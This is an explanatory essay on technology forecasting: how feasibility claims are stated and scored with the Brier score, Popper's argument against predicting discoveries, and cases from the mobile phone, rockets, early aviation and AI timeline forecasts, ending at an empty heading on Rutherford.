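# Predicting what people will be able to build: technology forecasts and the case of artificial intelligence

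## What does a forecast of a future technology claim, and how is it scored?

Technology forecasting means predicting what machines, materials and processes people will be able to make, how well these will work, and when. It became a discipline after the Second World War, when the US government wanted to know which technologies would matter militarily. The National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010), a survey of the field's methods, dates the field's start to *Toward New Horizons*, a 1945 study for the US Army Air Forces by a committee under the engineer Theodore von Kármán. Companies now use forecasts to plan products, and governments use them to allocate research money. Researchers also try to forecast how soon artificial intelligence (AI) will match people at most intellectual work.

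The field's history is full of errors in both directions: eminent scientists called machines impossible that engineers then built, and promoters promised machines within a decade that nobody has built yet. Judging these people fairly requires knowing what they claimed, which is often hard to determine. A feasibility forecast, in the strict sense, is a claim that a stated technical ability will or will not exist by a stated time. Many famous predictions give no date, or describe the ability so loosely that almost any outcome would fit.

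### Four claims that sound alike

The forecast "We will have portable telephones" can mean that physics allows them, that someone will make one work once, that they will work reliably at an acceptable cost, or that people will use them widely. Forecasters easily switch between these claims, partly because the field covers them all. *Technology forecasting*, an overview from the engineers' professional association IEEE, covers capability, cost and diffusion (the spread of a technology among its users) together.

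The claims can come true many years apart, as they did for the hand-held phone. After Heinrich Hertz produced radio waves in the late 1880s, physics was no obstacle to such a phone. In 1947 engineers at Bell Labs described the cellular layout, in which many small transmitters reuse the same few frequencies. Martin Cooper of Motorola made a call from a hand-held prototype on a New York street on 3 April 1973. Ten years later American regulators approved the first model for sale, Motorola's DynaTAC 8000X, which cost $3,995 and gave about half an hour of talk per charge. In 2002 the number of mobile subscriptions worldwide passed one billion and overtook the number of fixed lines.

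Someone who said in 1973 that portable phones were ten years off correctly predicted when they would go on sale, but was nearly two decades too early about when they would be in ordinary use. Even the 1983 date is open to argument, because hardly anyone except some executives found $3,995 an acceptable price, so a forecast about cost needs to state a price.

Different evidence also bears on each claim. A working prototype refutes a forecast that the technology could never work, but not a forecast that it would never be profitable. The National Research Council blames early misjudgments of the cell phone, the personal computer and the Internet on forecasters who did not imagine how falling prices would combine with network effects, in which each new user makes the network more valuable to the others. These technologies already worked when the forecasters misjudged their use.

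### Whether, when, and on what condition

A forecast of whether something will happen is a single probability, usually with a distant deadline. A forecast of when is a spread of probability over many years, and people who quote only the middle year leave out most of the forecast and can misread that year. In 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting methods, asked experts separately whether and when artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work, would arrive. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the median expert gives an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

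It would be natural to report this as "experts expect AGI by 2050". But the 2050 figure leaves out the 20% chance that the thing does not happen this century. Half of 80% is 40%, so the chance by 2050 is about 40%, and the date of even odds falls somewhere in the late 2050s. (This is rough, because medians from a panel do not multiply exactly.)

The date in that survey is a conditional forecast, meaning a probability that holds only if something else happens first. In technology the condition is usually money or policy. Suppose an engineer gives a new type of reactor a 60% chance of running by 2040 if the government pays for a prototype and 10% if it does not, and thinks the government has a 30% chance of paying. Her unconditional forecast is then 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.25, so a newspaper that prints the 60% without the condition more than doubles it. The usual way to score the 60% is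 to count it only if the government pays. This is fair as long as she stated the condition in advance. Otherwise, promoters could excuse a failed forecast by claiming after the deadline that it had depended on funding.

A forecast can change a great deal depending on the conditions it assumes. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, superforecasters (people with a record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments) put the risk that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* reports that their estimate more than quadrupled when they assumed that AGI or something comparable arrives by 2070.

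### Where the numbers come from

In *Beware the 'inside view'*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman describes a team he assembled in the 1970s to write a school textbook on judgment and decision making. After about a year, he asked the members to write down privately how much longer a finished draft would take, and their answers clustered around two years. He then asked the curriculum expert among them, Seymour Fox, how similar teams had fared. Fox recalled that about 40% had never finished and that the others had taken seven to ten years. He also rated Kahneman's team slightly below average. The team carried on and finished eight years later, but the education ministry never used the book.

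The two-year estimate came from the inside view, a forecast based on the details of the case itself, here the chapters written, the chapters left and the pace so far. Fox's figures gave the outside view, a forecast based on how a set of similar cases, called the reference class, turned out. Kahneman calls the accuracy of the seven-to-ten-year figure a fluke that proves nothing about the method. The better argument for the outside view is that small risks add up. Kahneman and Tversky (1977) point out in *Intuitive Prediction* that a building is finished on time only if there are no strikes, no late deliveries, no freak weather and so on. With ten such independent hazards at 5% each, the chance that at least one occurs is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Planners who consider the hazards one at a time find each one unlikely and leave them all out of the estimate.

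*From Nobel Prize to project management* quotes the American Planning Association's 2005 advice to planners to use reference classes alongside traditional methods, especially for non-routine projects. Choosing the class is harder for a new technology than for a bridge. Kahneman and Tversky describe the trade-off for a publisher who wants to predict a book's sales. Hardcover novels form a large but varied class. The author's earlier books are a closer match, but there are few of them, and the new book's sales may fall outside their range. For a new kind of product, there may be no obvious class. Forecasters can sometimes compare unlike machines by the percentage each ran over budget, even when their development costs are hard to compare. Kahneman and Tversky thought an expert predicting the date of a cure for leukemia had only the details of that case to go on.

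Their warnings are mostly about optimists. The outside view does restrain optimists, but it can also mislead sceptics. Any machine that is about to work for the first time belongs to a reference class with a success rate of zero, as did every attempt at powered flight before 1903.

Views of either sort reach the public in a few ways. The oldest is to ask one eminent person, which the National Research Council calls the "genius forecast" and considers particularly open to bias. A committee depends less on one person's biases, but a forceful member can sway it and groups drift toward agreement. The RAND Corporation, a research institute created to advise the US Air Force, devised the Delphi method to address these problems. Experts answer a questionnaire anonymously and give their reasons, the organisers send round a summary, and the experts revise their answers. This continues for several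 rounds, until the results settle or the planned rounds are complete. Some critics think the push for consensus suppresses useful dissent.

A survey usually has only one round. It is cheap and can reach thousands of people, but respondents face no penalty for careless answers, and small changes in wording can change the results a lot.

In a forecasting tournament, many people put probabilities on the same dated questions, and the organisers later score every forecast. IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research arm, sponsored a large tournament from 2011 to 2015. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, the tournament showed that tracking people's accuracy can identify forecasters and methods that do substantially better than baselines. A prediction market is similar, but participants trade contracts on an event and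 the price serves as the probability.

In trend extrapolation, a forecaster fits a curve to past measurements of performance or cost and extends it. Engineers did this for decades with Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. The method works while the causes of the trend persist, but a forecaster cannot determine from the curve alone when they will stop.

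### The Brier score

Weather forecasters were the first to need a fair way of marking probabilities. Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau had noticed that under many marking schemes a forecaster could do better by playing the system than by stating what he expected. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed the remedy that still bears his name. Write the outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, subtract it from the stated probability, and square the difference. Over N questions, take the average:

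Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (probability − outcome)²

Lower is better. Perfect foresight scores 0, total confidence in the wrong answer scores 1, and a person who says 50% to everything scores 0.25. (Brier added the errors for "rain" and "no rain" together, so his own figures run from 0 to 2 and are double those used here.)

When forecasts are scored by squared error, where lower is better, a forecaster gets her best expected score by stating the probability she believes. Suppose she believes the chance of rain is 30%. If she says 30%, her expected score is 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.21. If she rounds down to 0% to sound decisive, it is 0.30, and if she hedges at 50%, it is 0.25. In general, stating p while believing q adds (p − q)² to the expected score.

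Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. For example, it should rain on about 30% of the days for which a forecaster says 30%. Calibration is desirable, but it is easy to achieve without much skill. Brier gives ten forecasts for a period in which it rained three times. A forecaster who could not tell wet days from dry ones and said 30% every day would have been perfectly calibrated and would have scored 0.21. The actual forecasts scored better, at 0.095, because they put high probabilities on wet days and low ones on dry days.

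Now take a forecast about AI. The International Mathematical Olympiad is a yearly contest of six hard problems for school students. In July 2025 a version of Google DeepMind's (2025) Gemini model solved five of them, earning 35 of 42 points and reaching the gold-medal standard. Participants in the 2022 tournament had forecast the year in which this would happen. As the Forecasting Research Institute reports in *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters had given the outcome 2.3% and domain experts 8.6%. The scores are

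- superforecasters: (0.023 − 1)² = 0.955
- domain experts: (0.086 − 1)² = 0.835

Both scores are far worse than a forecast of 50% would have received. If no AI had reached gold by then, the scores would have been about 0.001 and 0.007. The superforecasters' extra confidence could have improved their score by less than 0.01, but instead made it worse by 0.12.

This does not show that 2.3% was the wrong number. A flawless forecaster who gives that figure to a hundred unrelated events should expect two or three of them to happen. Anyone who hears about only one of those two or three will think the forecaster made a mistake.

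The surprise is still evidence about which group to trust. The domain experts gave the outcome 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters did, so a person who had trusted the groups equally should now trust the experts 3.7 times as much on questions of this kind. The AI researcher Paul Christiano made a similar calculation for a bet on the olympiad with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who thought a gold by 2025 was more likely than Christiano did. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano suggested that Yudkowsky should get twice as much weight as him if Yudkowsky won, and that he should get 1.1 times as much weight as Yudkowsky if he won himself. He added that it would also be reasonable not to update much, since neither of them had thought carefully about the question.

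Over many questions, bad luck becomes a less plausible explanation for a poor record. If a forecaster gives 2.3% to each of a hundred independent events and ten of them happen, the chance of so many, if her forecasts were right, is below one in five thousand. Smaller errors take more questions to detect. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, stress how many outcomes it takes to tell a good 70% forecast from a poor 60% one. If 70% is right, the person who says 60% scores worse by only 0.01 on average, and it takes some 340 independent questions for that gap to reach twice its standard error. Independence is hard to achieve, because one unexpected advance in AI can upset all ten forecasts of how it will do in ten different exams.

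A forecast can't be scored until someone decides whether the event happened, and that decision can depend heavily on the forecast's wording. The olympiad's coordinators certified Google's gold-level score. OpenAI also announced one, but Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025) reported that the company had not entered the contest and had run its model on the problems itself. If OpenAI's had been the only result, people would have disagreed about whether the forecast "an AI will win gold" had come true. Metaculus' *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* (2021), a question on a public forecasting site, is limited to open-source AI, so on its plain wording a gold for a model that a company keeps private would not count.

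Broad terms cause more confusion. The superforecasters of the 2022 tournament gave even odds that "advanced AI" would exist by 2060. Yet *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* reports that their median for "transformative AI", usually meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did, was 3.75% by 2070. Somebody who remembers only that they were asked about powerful AI could quote them as believers or as sceptics. To make a question about AGI scorable, the organisers asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that it exists, though the answer will depend on his judgment as well as on what AI can do.

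Even carefully worded questions sometimes can't be scored. Bosse and colleagues say about 8% of Metaculus questions are annulled. When an expert checked 100 questions written by their software, three had to be thrown out because the promised data did not exist. In one of those cases, a US government shutdown had halted the data collection.

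## Can an invention be predicted before anyone knows how to make it?

The philosopher Karl Popper argued that nobody can predict discoveries, and his argument applies to any invention that depends on one. He made it in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), a book about politics. By "historicism" he meant theories, Marxism above all, that claim to know laws from which the next stages of history follow. His argument against them runs:

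1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. So nobody can predict the future course of history.
4. So no scientific theory of historical development can serve as a basis for prediction.
5. So historicism fails.

The whole argument depends on premise 2. *Can we predict the future course of history?* quotes Popper's reason for it: if knowledge really grows, "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow." Anyone who could fully describe tomorrow's discovery today would already have made it. Popper found this convincing but admitted that it was not a logical proof. He offered a separate proof, published only in 1982, that no scientific predictor, human or machine, can predict its own future results by scientific methods. Roughly, if a machine works out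 today what it will find tomorrow, it has already found it today. Popper thought this also held for whole societies of predictors, so adding a cleverer forecaster would not help.

He allowed that economists, for example, can predict what will happen under stated conditions. His argument rules out prediction only to the extent that new knowledge affects the outcome. It has little bearing on predictions about a bridge of a familiar type, but it matters a great deal for a cure that depends on biology nobody has worked out yet.

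### The wheel and the reactor

In *After Virtue* (1981), the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre retells an example of Popper's. A man in the Old Stone Age predicts that someone will invent the wheel within ten years. His companion asks what a wheel is. The man describes the rim, the spokes and the hub, then realizes that he has just invented it. MacIntyre concludes that nobody can predict a radically new concept, because stating the prediction requires having the concept.

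MacIntyre includes the word "radically" to meet the objection that people have predicted inventions. Jules Verne, for example, wrote about flying machines long before the Wright brothers flew. MacIntyre answers that anyone who knows what a bird is and what a machine is can put the two together, so the idea of a flying machine was new but not radically new. He also counts only predictions with rational grounds, which excludes lucky guesses.

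In *Hazards of Prophecy*, the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke (1962) makes a similar distinction between machines. Archimedes or Leonardo da Vinci would have marveled at the workmanship of a diesel engine or a helicopter, but would soon have seen how most of it worked. A television set or a nuclear reactor would have baffled them. Clarke imagines telling a nineteenth-century scientist that two pieces of a certain metal do nothing when apart, but release as much energy as ten thousand tons of burning coal when suddenly brought together. The scientist would have called it magic. He could not have given the atomic bomb even a low probability, because he had never thought of it.

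MacIntyre also argues that nobody will ever write a program that studies the present state of mathematics, and the talents of living mathematicians, and picks out some unproved statements that someone will prove within ten years. He infers this from the logician Alonzo Church's 1936 theorem that no mechanical procedure can determine, for every statement in a system rich enough to express arithmetic, whether it has a proof. The inference doesn't follow, because Church's theorem rules out a procedure that gives the right verdict on every statement, while MacIntyre's program only has to identify some statements that will be proved. It could be right about most of its picks without contradicting any theorem.

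His historical example is also weak. He says that nobody could rationally have predicted the computing work that rests on Alan Turing's theorem of the 1930s before Turing proved it, and then mentions Charles Babbage as a possible exception. Babbage is a large exception because, according to Clarke, he worked out the principles of automatic computing machines about a century before anyone built one fast enough to matter. Clarke blames the delay on imprecise nineteenth-century machine tools. That may be too simple, because in 1991 London's Science Museum completed the calculating section of one of Babbage's simpler designs, using tolerances that workshops of his day could have met. Money and quarrels probably contributed to the delay as well.

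### Prediction, prophecy and use

The physicist David Deutsch turned Popper's argument into a rule for forecasters in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He says forecasters are predicting when they reason from a good explanation of how something works, and prophesying when they claim to know something that depends on knowledge nobody has yet. In *Against Bayesianism*, the podcaster Joe Walker asked him why the future of civilisation is unpredictable. Deutsch answered that someone forecasting energy in 1900 could not have accounted for nuclear power, because physicists had only just discovered radioactivity and did not know that it could be a source of energy.

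Deutsch then supposes that someone had magically told the forecaster about nuclear power. The forecaster might have concluded that carbon dioxide would not build up in the air, since people would need much less coal. He would have been wrong, partly because he could not have foreseen the environmental movement that turned against nuclear power. So a forecaster can predict an invention correctly and still be wrong about its effects.

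The economic historian Nathan Rosenberg collected cases in which even the inventors failed to foresee how their inventions would be used. Guglielmo Marconi expected radio to be used mainly where wires could not go, especially between ships and the shore, and did not foresee broadcasting. Lawyers at Bell Labs at first saw no reason to patent the laser, because light had never mattered to the telephone business. In his 1996 essay on uncertainty and technological change, Rosenberg gives several reasons for such mistakes. New devices usually start out crude, which makes it hard to tell how much they will improve. Inventors also tend to have one problem in mind, while the largest uses may be in another industry.

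An invention's value is also hard to predict because it can depend on other inventions. The laser was of little use for telephone calls until engineers could make glass fibres clear enough to carry its light over long distances, so even someone who understood the laser perfectly in 1960 would have had to predict those fibres to foresee this use. Rosenberg notes that the best transatlantic telephone cable of 1966 carried 138 conversations at once, while the first fibre-optic one, laid in 1988, could carry 40,000.

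### Does the argument rule out a probability?

In *Historical Laws* (1959), Herbert Marcuse complained that it was often hard to tell who had held the theory Popper was attacking, and said it was too early to consider that theory defeated. In *Predictability and the growth of knowledge* (2004), Eerik Lagerspetz defends Popper's argument against some critics but finds that it rests on a weak form of historicism. This is plausible, because "knowledge will keep growing and will keep changing history" is itself a general claim about the future.

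Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* makes a simpler objection to Popper's logic. Popper defines future knowledge as whatever people will know later and do not know now, so it is trivially true that nobody has any of it now, but this does not show that there will be any. The article compares a professor who tells his class that they will get some exam questions wrong, because nobody can know the answer to a question whose answer he doesn't know. That is true of such questions, but the exam may not contain any. The article grants that people have constantly learned things nobody expected and will surely go on doing so. But that argument rests on a well-supported generalisation about the past, which can have exceptions, rather than on logic.

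Mises Wire also mentions, but does not rely on, a reply that matters more for technology. Early in the twentieth century, some people predicted television without knowing how to make it. They described what the device would do but not how it would work. Popper's argument does not apply to such a forecast, because the forecaster does not claim to know the discovery. Even MacIntyre's Stone Age prophet could have predicted that within ten years someone would find a much easier way to move heavy loads than dragging them.

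Governments have offered money for inventions that people could describe but not yet make. In 1714 the British Parliament offered up to £20,000 for a method of finding a ship's longitude at sea. Nobody knew whether the answer would come from a better clock or from better tables of the Moon's motion, and by the late 1760s both worked. But being able to state a problem clearly is no evidence that it has a solution. People have also described perpetual-motion machines, and kings paid alchemists to turn lead into gold.

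Deutsch would not accept even a probability here. *The Unknowable Future*, from noah's notes, quotes him as denying that a good explanation can predict "the outcome, or the probability of an outcome" in such cases. He does accept some probabilities. He told Walker that astronomers can calculate the chance that a rock from the asteroid belt will hit the Earth in the next thousand years, because they have a good explanation of how such rocks move. He said they have no such explanation for objects from elsewhere in the galaxy, so he rejects any probability for those. He also rejects the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a one-in-six chance of existential catastrophe within a century.

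This goes further than Popper's logic does. A forecaster can consistently say, "I don't know how anyone will do this, and I think the chance that someone does it by 2040 is 30%." If her probabilities for many such milestones prove well calibrated, they contained information, whether or not she could explain them. Deutsch can fairly answer that without an explanation, nobody knows when her calibration will fail. That is a reason to check such forecasters against the record and to trust them less when conditions change, but it does not show that their probabilities are meaningless. MacIntyre himself accepts that scholars have explained how often certain kinds of discovery occur, even though nobody could have predicted the discoveries themselves.

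Popper's argument is stronger for questions that nobody thinks to ask. A panel in 1890 could have estimated the probability of flying machines and faster ships, but not of the nuclear reactor, so its picture of the twentieth century would have been badly wrong even if all its estimates had been sensible. Unexpected discoveries also change the odds on questions people have already asked, so a forecast about a distant date should spread its probability widely.

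### What people can know early

Sometimes a forecaster can do better than assign odds, because part of the answer is already available. The laws of physics set limits that hold for every design, including designs that nobody has thought of. From the work that the French engineer Sadi Carnot published in 1824, physicists derived the greatest share of heat that any engine can turn into work:

maximum efficiency = 1 − (temperature of the cold side / temperature of the hot side)

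The temperatures in the formula are measured from absolute zero. An engine that takes in heat at 800 kelvin and gives off the rest at 300 kelvin can convert at most 1 − 300/800, or 62.5%, of the heat into work. In Carnot's day steam engines converted less than a tenth. Their builders could tell from the formula that engines could be much more efficient and what the limit was, but not how close anyone would get to it, or when.

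Limits of this kind are reliable only if people distinguish the law from their list of known ways to satisfy it. Clarke's nineteenth-century scientist would have said, correctly, that energy cannot come from nowhere. He would then have wrongly concluded that two lumps of metal could not contain so much energy, because he knew only of sources such as chemical reactions, batteries and coiled springs.

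An existence proof is evidence that an invention is possible. Birds showed that physics allows a heavier-than-air body to fly under its own power. They did not show that a machine the size of a person could do it, because doubling every dimension of a bird multiplies its weight by eight but its wing area by only four. The larger bird must fly about 40% faster to stay up, and the power it needs grows faster than the power its muscles can supply. Birds also didn't help predict when people would fly, since people had watched them throughout human history but did not fly a powered airplane until 1903.

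Human brains are good evidence that a physical system can be intelligent. A brain weighs about 1.4 kilograms and runs on roughly 20 watts, so if thinking is a physical process, matter can be arranged to do everything that human thinking does. This doesn't show that digital computers are a suitable kind of system, which the physicist Roger Penrose has long disputed, or that engineers can find a design by a quicker method than evolution. It also doesn't show whether this will take ten years or five hundred.

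Deutsch applies this reasoning to ageing. He told Walker that no known law of physics limits the human lifespan, and that most microorganisms have no such limit. He therefore conjectures that people will eventually stop dying of old age. But when Walker reminded him that he had written in his book of immortality within the next few lifetimes, he agreed that any claim that something will happen "within X years" would be a prophecy and that he should not have made one. Microorganisms are also a rather distant example, because they show that life in general does not require ageing, but not that a human body could avoid it.

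An engineer can sometimes show by calculation that a machine is possible, even when there is no example in nature. K. Eric Drexler, an American engineer known for his work on molecular machines, calls this exploratory engineering and used it at length in *Nanosystems* (1992). An exploratory engineer asks only whether known physics permits a certain kind of machine. Unlike an ordinary engineer, he doesn't have to build it with today's tools or sell it against today's rivals. Because the machine doesn't have to compete, he can accept lower performance in exchange for more confidence that the design would work. If he calculates that a part will fail at a load of 100 units, he designs it to carry only 10, so the design would work even if the calculation were far off.

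Drexler's designs for very small computers, which work by sliding molecule-sized rods, show the method. He expected electronic devices to be faster, but he used rods because he could calculate their behaviour with more confidence. The result is a lower bound, meaning that future engineers should be able to do at least this well.

Safety margins protect against errors in the quantities a designer includes, but not against effects the designer leaves out. The chemist and Nobel laureate Richard Smalley accused Drexler of leaving out important chemistry, arguing that the "fingers" of a machine that placed atoms one at a time would be too thick and too sticky. Drexler replied that his designs had no such fingers. Nobody has settled the dispute by building the general-purpose molecular factory that Drexler described. He may still be right about the physics, since exploratory engineering leaves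 open how to get from present tools to the design, what that would cost, and whether anyone will pay for it.

### The rocket equation

Space travel is the best case for this kind of reasoning, because engineers eventually built the machines. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, a Russian schoolteacher, published an equation that gives the speed a rocket can gain:

velocity gain = exhaust velocity × ln(full mass / empty mass)

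Here ln is the natural logarithm, the full mass includes the fuel (with the oxygen to burn it), and the empty mass is everything left once the fuel is gone. The logarithm appears because a rocket has to carry its own fuel. Each kilogram it throws backwards adds a little speed, and adds more as the rocket gets lighter. The first kilograms burned mostly push the fuel that will burn later.

Reaching a low orbit takes a velocity gain of about 9.4 km/s, of which roughly 7.8 is the speed of the orbit and the rest makes up for gravity and air resistance on the way. Turned round, the equation gives the necessary ratio of full to empty mass as e raised to the power (velocity gain / exhaust velocity):

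- With an exhaust velocity of 4.4 km/s, about what hydrogen and oxygen give, the ratio is e^(9.4/4.4), or about 8.5.
- With 3.0 km/s, closer to kerosene and oxygen near the ground, it is e^(9.4/3.0), or about 23.

A ratio of 8.5 leaves nearly 12% of the launch weight for tanks, engines and cargo together, while a ratio of 23 leaves just over 4%. Suppose tanks and engines make up a tenth of the weight of a fuelled stage. A single-stage rocket with the slower exhaust cannot reach orbit, because its tanks and engines alone would weigh more than twice the 4% available. But if the rocket has two stages that each provide half the speed, and drops the first when it is empty, about 1.5% of the launch weight can reach orbit as cargo. Someone could have worked this out with pencil and paper decades before anyone could build the rocket.

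In 1926 the chemist A. W. Bickerton reached the opposite conclusion by calculation. In a paper quoted in Clarke's *Profiles of the Future*, he called shooting at the Moon a foolish idea. To escape the Earth, he said, a projectile needs a speed of 7 miles a second (11.3 km/s). A gram moving at that speed has 15,180 calories of energy. Nitroglycerine, which he took to be the most violent explosive, yields less than 1,500 calories per gram. So, he argued, even an explosive with nothing to carry has less than a tenth of the energy it needs to escape.

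The arithmetic is correct. Nitroglycerine was a poor choice, since hydrogen burning in oxygen releases more than twice as much energy per gram, but by Bickerton's reasoning even a better fuel would fail, because no chemical fuel comes near 15,180 calories per gram. His mistake was to assume that the explosive has to escape too. A rocket leaves its burnt fuel behind, so many grams of fuel can give their energy to one gram of cargo.

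Bickerton's own figures show that a rocket could escape the Earth. If all the energy of nitroglycerine, at 1,500 calories per gram, went into the motion of the exhaust, the exhaust would move at about 3.5 km/s. The rocket equation then gives a mass ratio of about 24 for a velocity gain of 11.3 km/s. Each gram that escapes would therefore need 23 grams of explosive, which hold 34,500 calories, and the escaping gram takes 15,180 of them. Gravity and air resistance would push the ratio nearer to 40, and nobody would want to build an engine that burns nitroglycerine. These problems make the engineering hard, but they don't make escape impossible, as Bickerton claimed it was. As Clarke says, Tsiolkovsky and two other rocket pioneers, Robert Goddard and Hermann Oberth, had worked out the principles of spaceflight years or decades before such critics made fun of it. Clarke calls it a failure of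 nerve when people refuse to accept what known facts already imply.

The Soviet probe Luna 2 hit the Moon in September 1959, 33 years after Bickerton's paper and 56 after Tsiolkovsky's. Tsiolkovsky had proposed burning liquid hydrogen with liquid oxygen, but no rocket stage flew successfully on that mixture until 1963. He could calculate the fuel such flights would need, but their dates depended on the German army's decision to pay for the V-2 missile and on the arms race that followed.

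## Why have experts called buildable machines impossible or remote?

In *Profiles of the Future* (1962), Clarke contrasts failures of nerve like Bickerton's with failures of imagination, in which an expert reasons correctly from the known facts but doesn't allow for a decisive fact that is still undiscovered. Clarke's example is the philosopher Auguste Comte, who wrote in 1835 that people would never learn what the stars are made of. In 1859, Gustav Kirchhoff and Robert Bunsen were identifying chemical elements by the light they give off, and astronomers soon applied the method to starlight.

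Clarke distinguished failures of nerve from failures of imagination by what people knew at the time. An expert's failure was one of nerve if the facts that made the machine possible were already available, and one of imagination if someone still had to discover them. Anyone at the time could have caught a failure of nerve by doing the calculation. A failure of imagination is harder to catch, but a forecaster can guard against it by saying "not by any method we know" instead of "never".

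Clarke thought too much knowledge could make experts worse at judging what can be built. His First Law holds that a distinguished but elderly scientist is almost certainly right when he calls something possible, and very probably wrong when he calls it impossible. He accused the astronomer Simon Newcomb of a failure of nerve and the physicist Ernest Rutherford of a failure of imagination, but neither label fits very well.

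### Newcomb and the flying machine

Samuel Langley, head of the Smithsonian Institution, built a piloted flying machine with War Department money, and on 7 October 1903 it fell into the Potomac River. On 22 October the magazine *The Independent* ran an article by Newcomb on the outlook for such machines. The Wright brothers flew eight weeks later.

Newcomb (1906) reprinted the article with some changes in *Side-lights on Astronomy and Kindred Fields*. His main argument is that weight grows faster than wing area as a flying machine gets larger, a problem that large birds also face. A watchmaker might build a tiny machine that could carry a button around a room, but a copy twice as large could carry no more than four buttons, and a large enough copy could not lift itself.

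This is correct for copies of a single design, but it doesn't show that the limit comes before the machine is big enough to carry a person. Where the limit falls depends on how much engines and wings weigh, and Newcomb gives no figures for either. Alexander Graham Bell had already pointed out that a builder could avoid the problem by changing the design as the machine grew. Newcomb called this "quite true" but kept his conclusion.

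Some of the missing figures were available. In 1901 the engineer Octave Chanute, who had collected the world's research on flight, introduced a talk by Wilbur Wright, later published as *Some Aeronautical Experiments* (Wright, 1901). Chanute said that the lightest steam engines had weighed 60 pounds per horsepower fifteen years earlier, and that engines had improved greatly since. The Wrights' 1903 engine weighed about 180 pounds and gave about 12 horsepower, or 15 pounds per horsepower. At the old ratio it would have weighed 720 pounds, more than their entire airplane without its pilot. Newcomb asked only whether steam or electricity could power a flying machine, but the Wrights' engine burned gasoline, as did Langley's, which was even lighter for its power.

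Newcomb also pictured the wing as a sheet of metal. In his 1901 article *Is the Airship Coming?*, he said a flying machine would need a metal so light and rigid that a sheet 20 metres square and a millimetre thick would weigh no more than a ton and be as stiff as a board. Aluminium is about light enough, but no metal sheet that thin is nearly stiff enough. The Wrights relied on the wings' structure for stiffness instead. They stretched cloth over wooden ribs and braced two wings against each other with wires, as Chanute had done in an 1896 glider. Together, their wings had about an eighth of the area of Newcomb's sheet.

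Newcomb thought landing might be an even worse problem. "How is he ever going to stop?" he asked of the pilot, in a passage *Second Thoughts* (Futility Closet, 2024) traces to the 1903 article. An airplane loses lift as it slows down. Newcomb considered tilting the wings upward, but objected that this would increase the air resistance. Pilots do land by raising the nose just above the ground, which gives the wings more lift for their speed while the extra resistance slows the airplane. Otto Lilienthal had made about 2,000 glides in Germany in the 1890s, and Chanute, in *Chanute Experiments*, recommended testing full-sized gliders with a person aboard.

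By Clarke's test this was a failure of nerve, because the facts were available. But Clarke also says that Newcomb lacked the courage to face them, which assumes he knew them. Newcomb's article discusses Langley, Bell and the inventor Hiram Maxim, but none of the glider pilots, so he may not have read about the pilots' work.

Newcomb's claim was also narrower than people usually remember. He said that no combination of *known* materials, machinery and forces could make a practical flying machine, and he left room for new discoveries. In the 1903 article, quoted in Today in Science History's *Simon Newcomb Quotes*, he called it "quite likely" that the twentieth century would find forces that let people fly between continents. In the 1906 book this became "not impossible", so he had grown more doubtful after the Wrights flew. The same chapter contains his best-known sentence, that the demonstration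 against flight with known means seemed to him as complete as a physical demonstration could be. That sentence may not date from 1903, because Newcomb says in the preface that the chapter draws on two magazines, but he still published it in the book more than two years after the first flight.

By 1908 he accepted that airplanes could fly, but thought they would be of little use. The Dominion's *The Limits of Flight* (1908) summarises his new argument that airplanes could not carry much without unmanageably large wings, stop in the air for repairs, or serve as weapons. Armies were using airplanes within a few years.

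### Wilbur Wright's fifty years

Wilbur Wright knew much more about flying than Newcomb did, but in 1901 he was just as pessimistic. That summer he and his brother Orville tested the largest glider anyone had ever flown. It produced about a third of the lift they had calculated and kept diving into the sand. Wilbur was discouraged, though accounts of what he said differ. Business Jet Traveler's *5 Bad Past Predictions about Aviation* quotes his 1908 confession that he had told Orville in 1901 that man would not fly for fifty years. The U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission's *Further Gliding and Wind Tunnel Experiments* reports that he said it would not happen in their lifetime, and adds that Orville remembered "a thousand years".

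Wilbur took his own failure as evidence that the problem was beyond anyone of his time. But part of the trouble was a wrong number. The brothers calculated lift with a standard formula:

lift = k × wing area × speed² × lift coefficient

The lift coefficient depends on the wing's shape and angle. The constant k describes how hard moving air pushes, and engineers had accepted a value of 0.005 for almost 150 years. The brothers built a wind tunnel that autumn and worked out that k was closer to 0.0033, so the old value overstated lift by about half. They had also ignored that their wings had different proportions from Lilienthal's. By mid-December, four months after Wilbur's forecast, they had the data they needed for a better glider, and two years later they flew.

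Wilbur said in 1908 that this mistake had put him off prediction for good. Yet in a letter that January, *Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute*, he stood by a prediction that anyone else would need at least five years to solve the problem independently. Twelve days later Henri Farman flew a kilometre in a closed circle, as Scientific American's *M. Henri Farman's 1908 Prize-Winning Flight* (1908) reports, and in July 1909 Louis Blériot flew across the English Channel. French builders had read about the Wrights' gliders, so Wilbur could have argued that their solution wasn't independent. His letter also mentions three rivals who had been too optimistic, predicting two years earlier that someone in France would outdo the Wrights within three months.

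### Rutherford's moonshine

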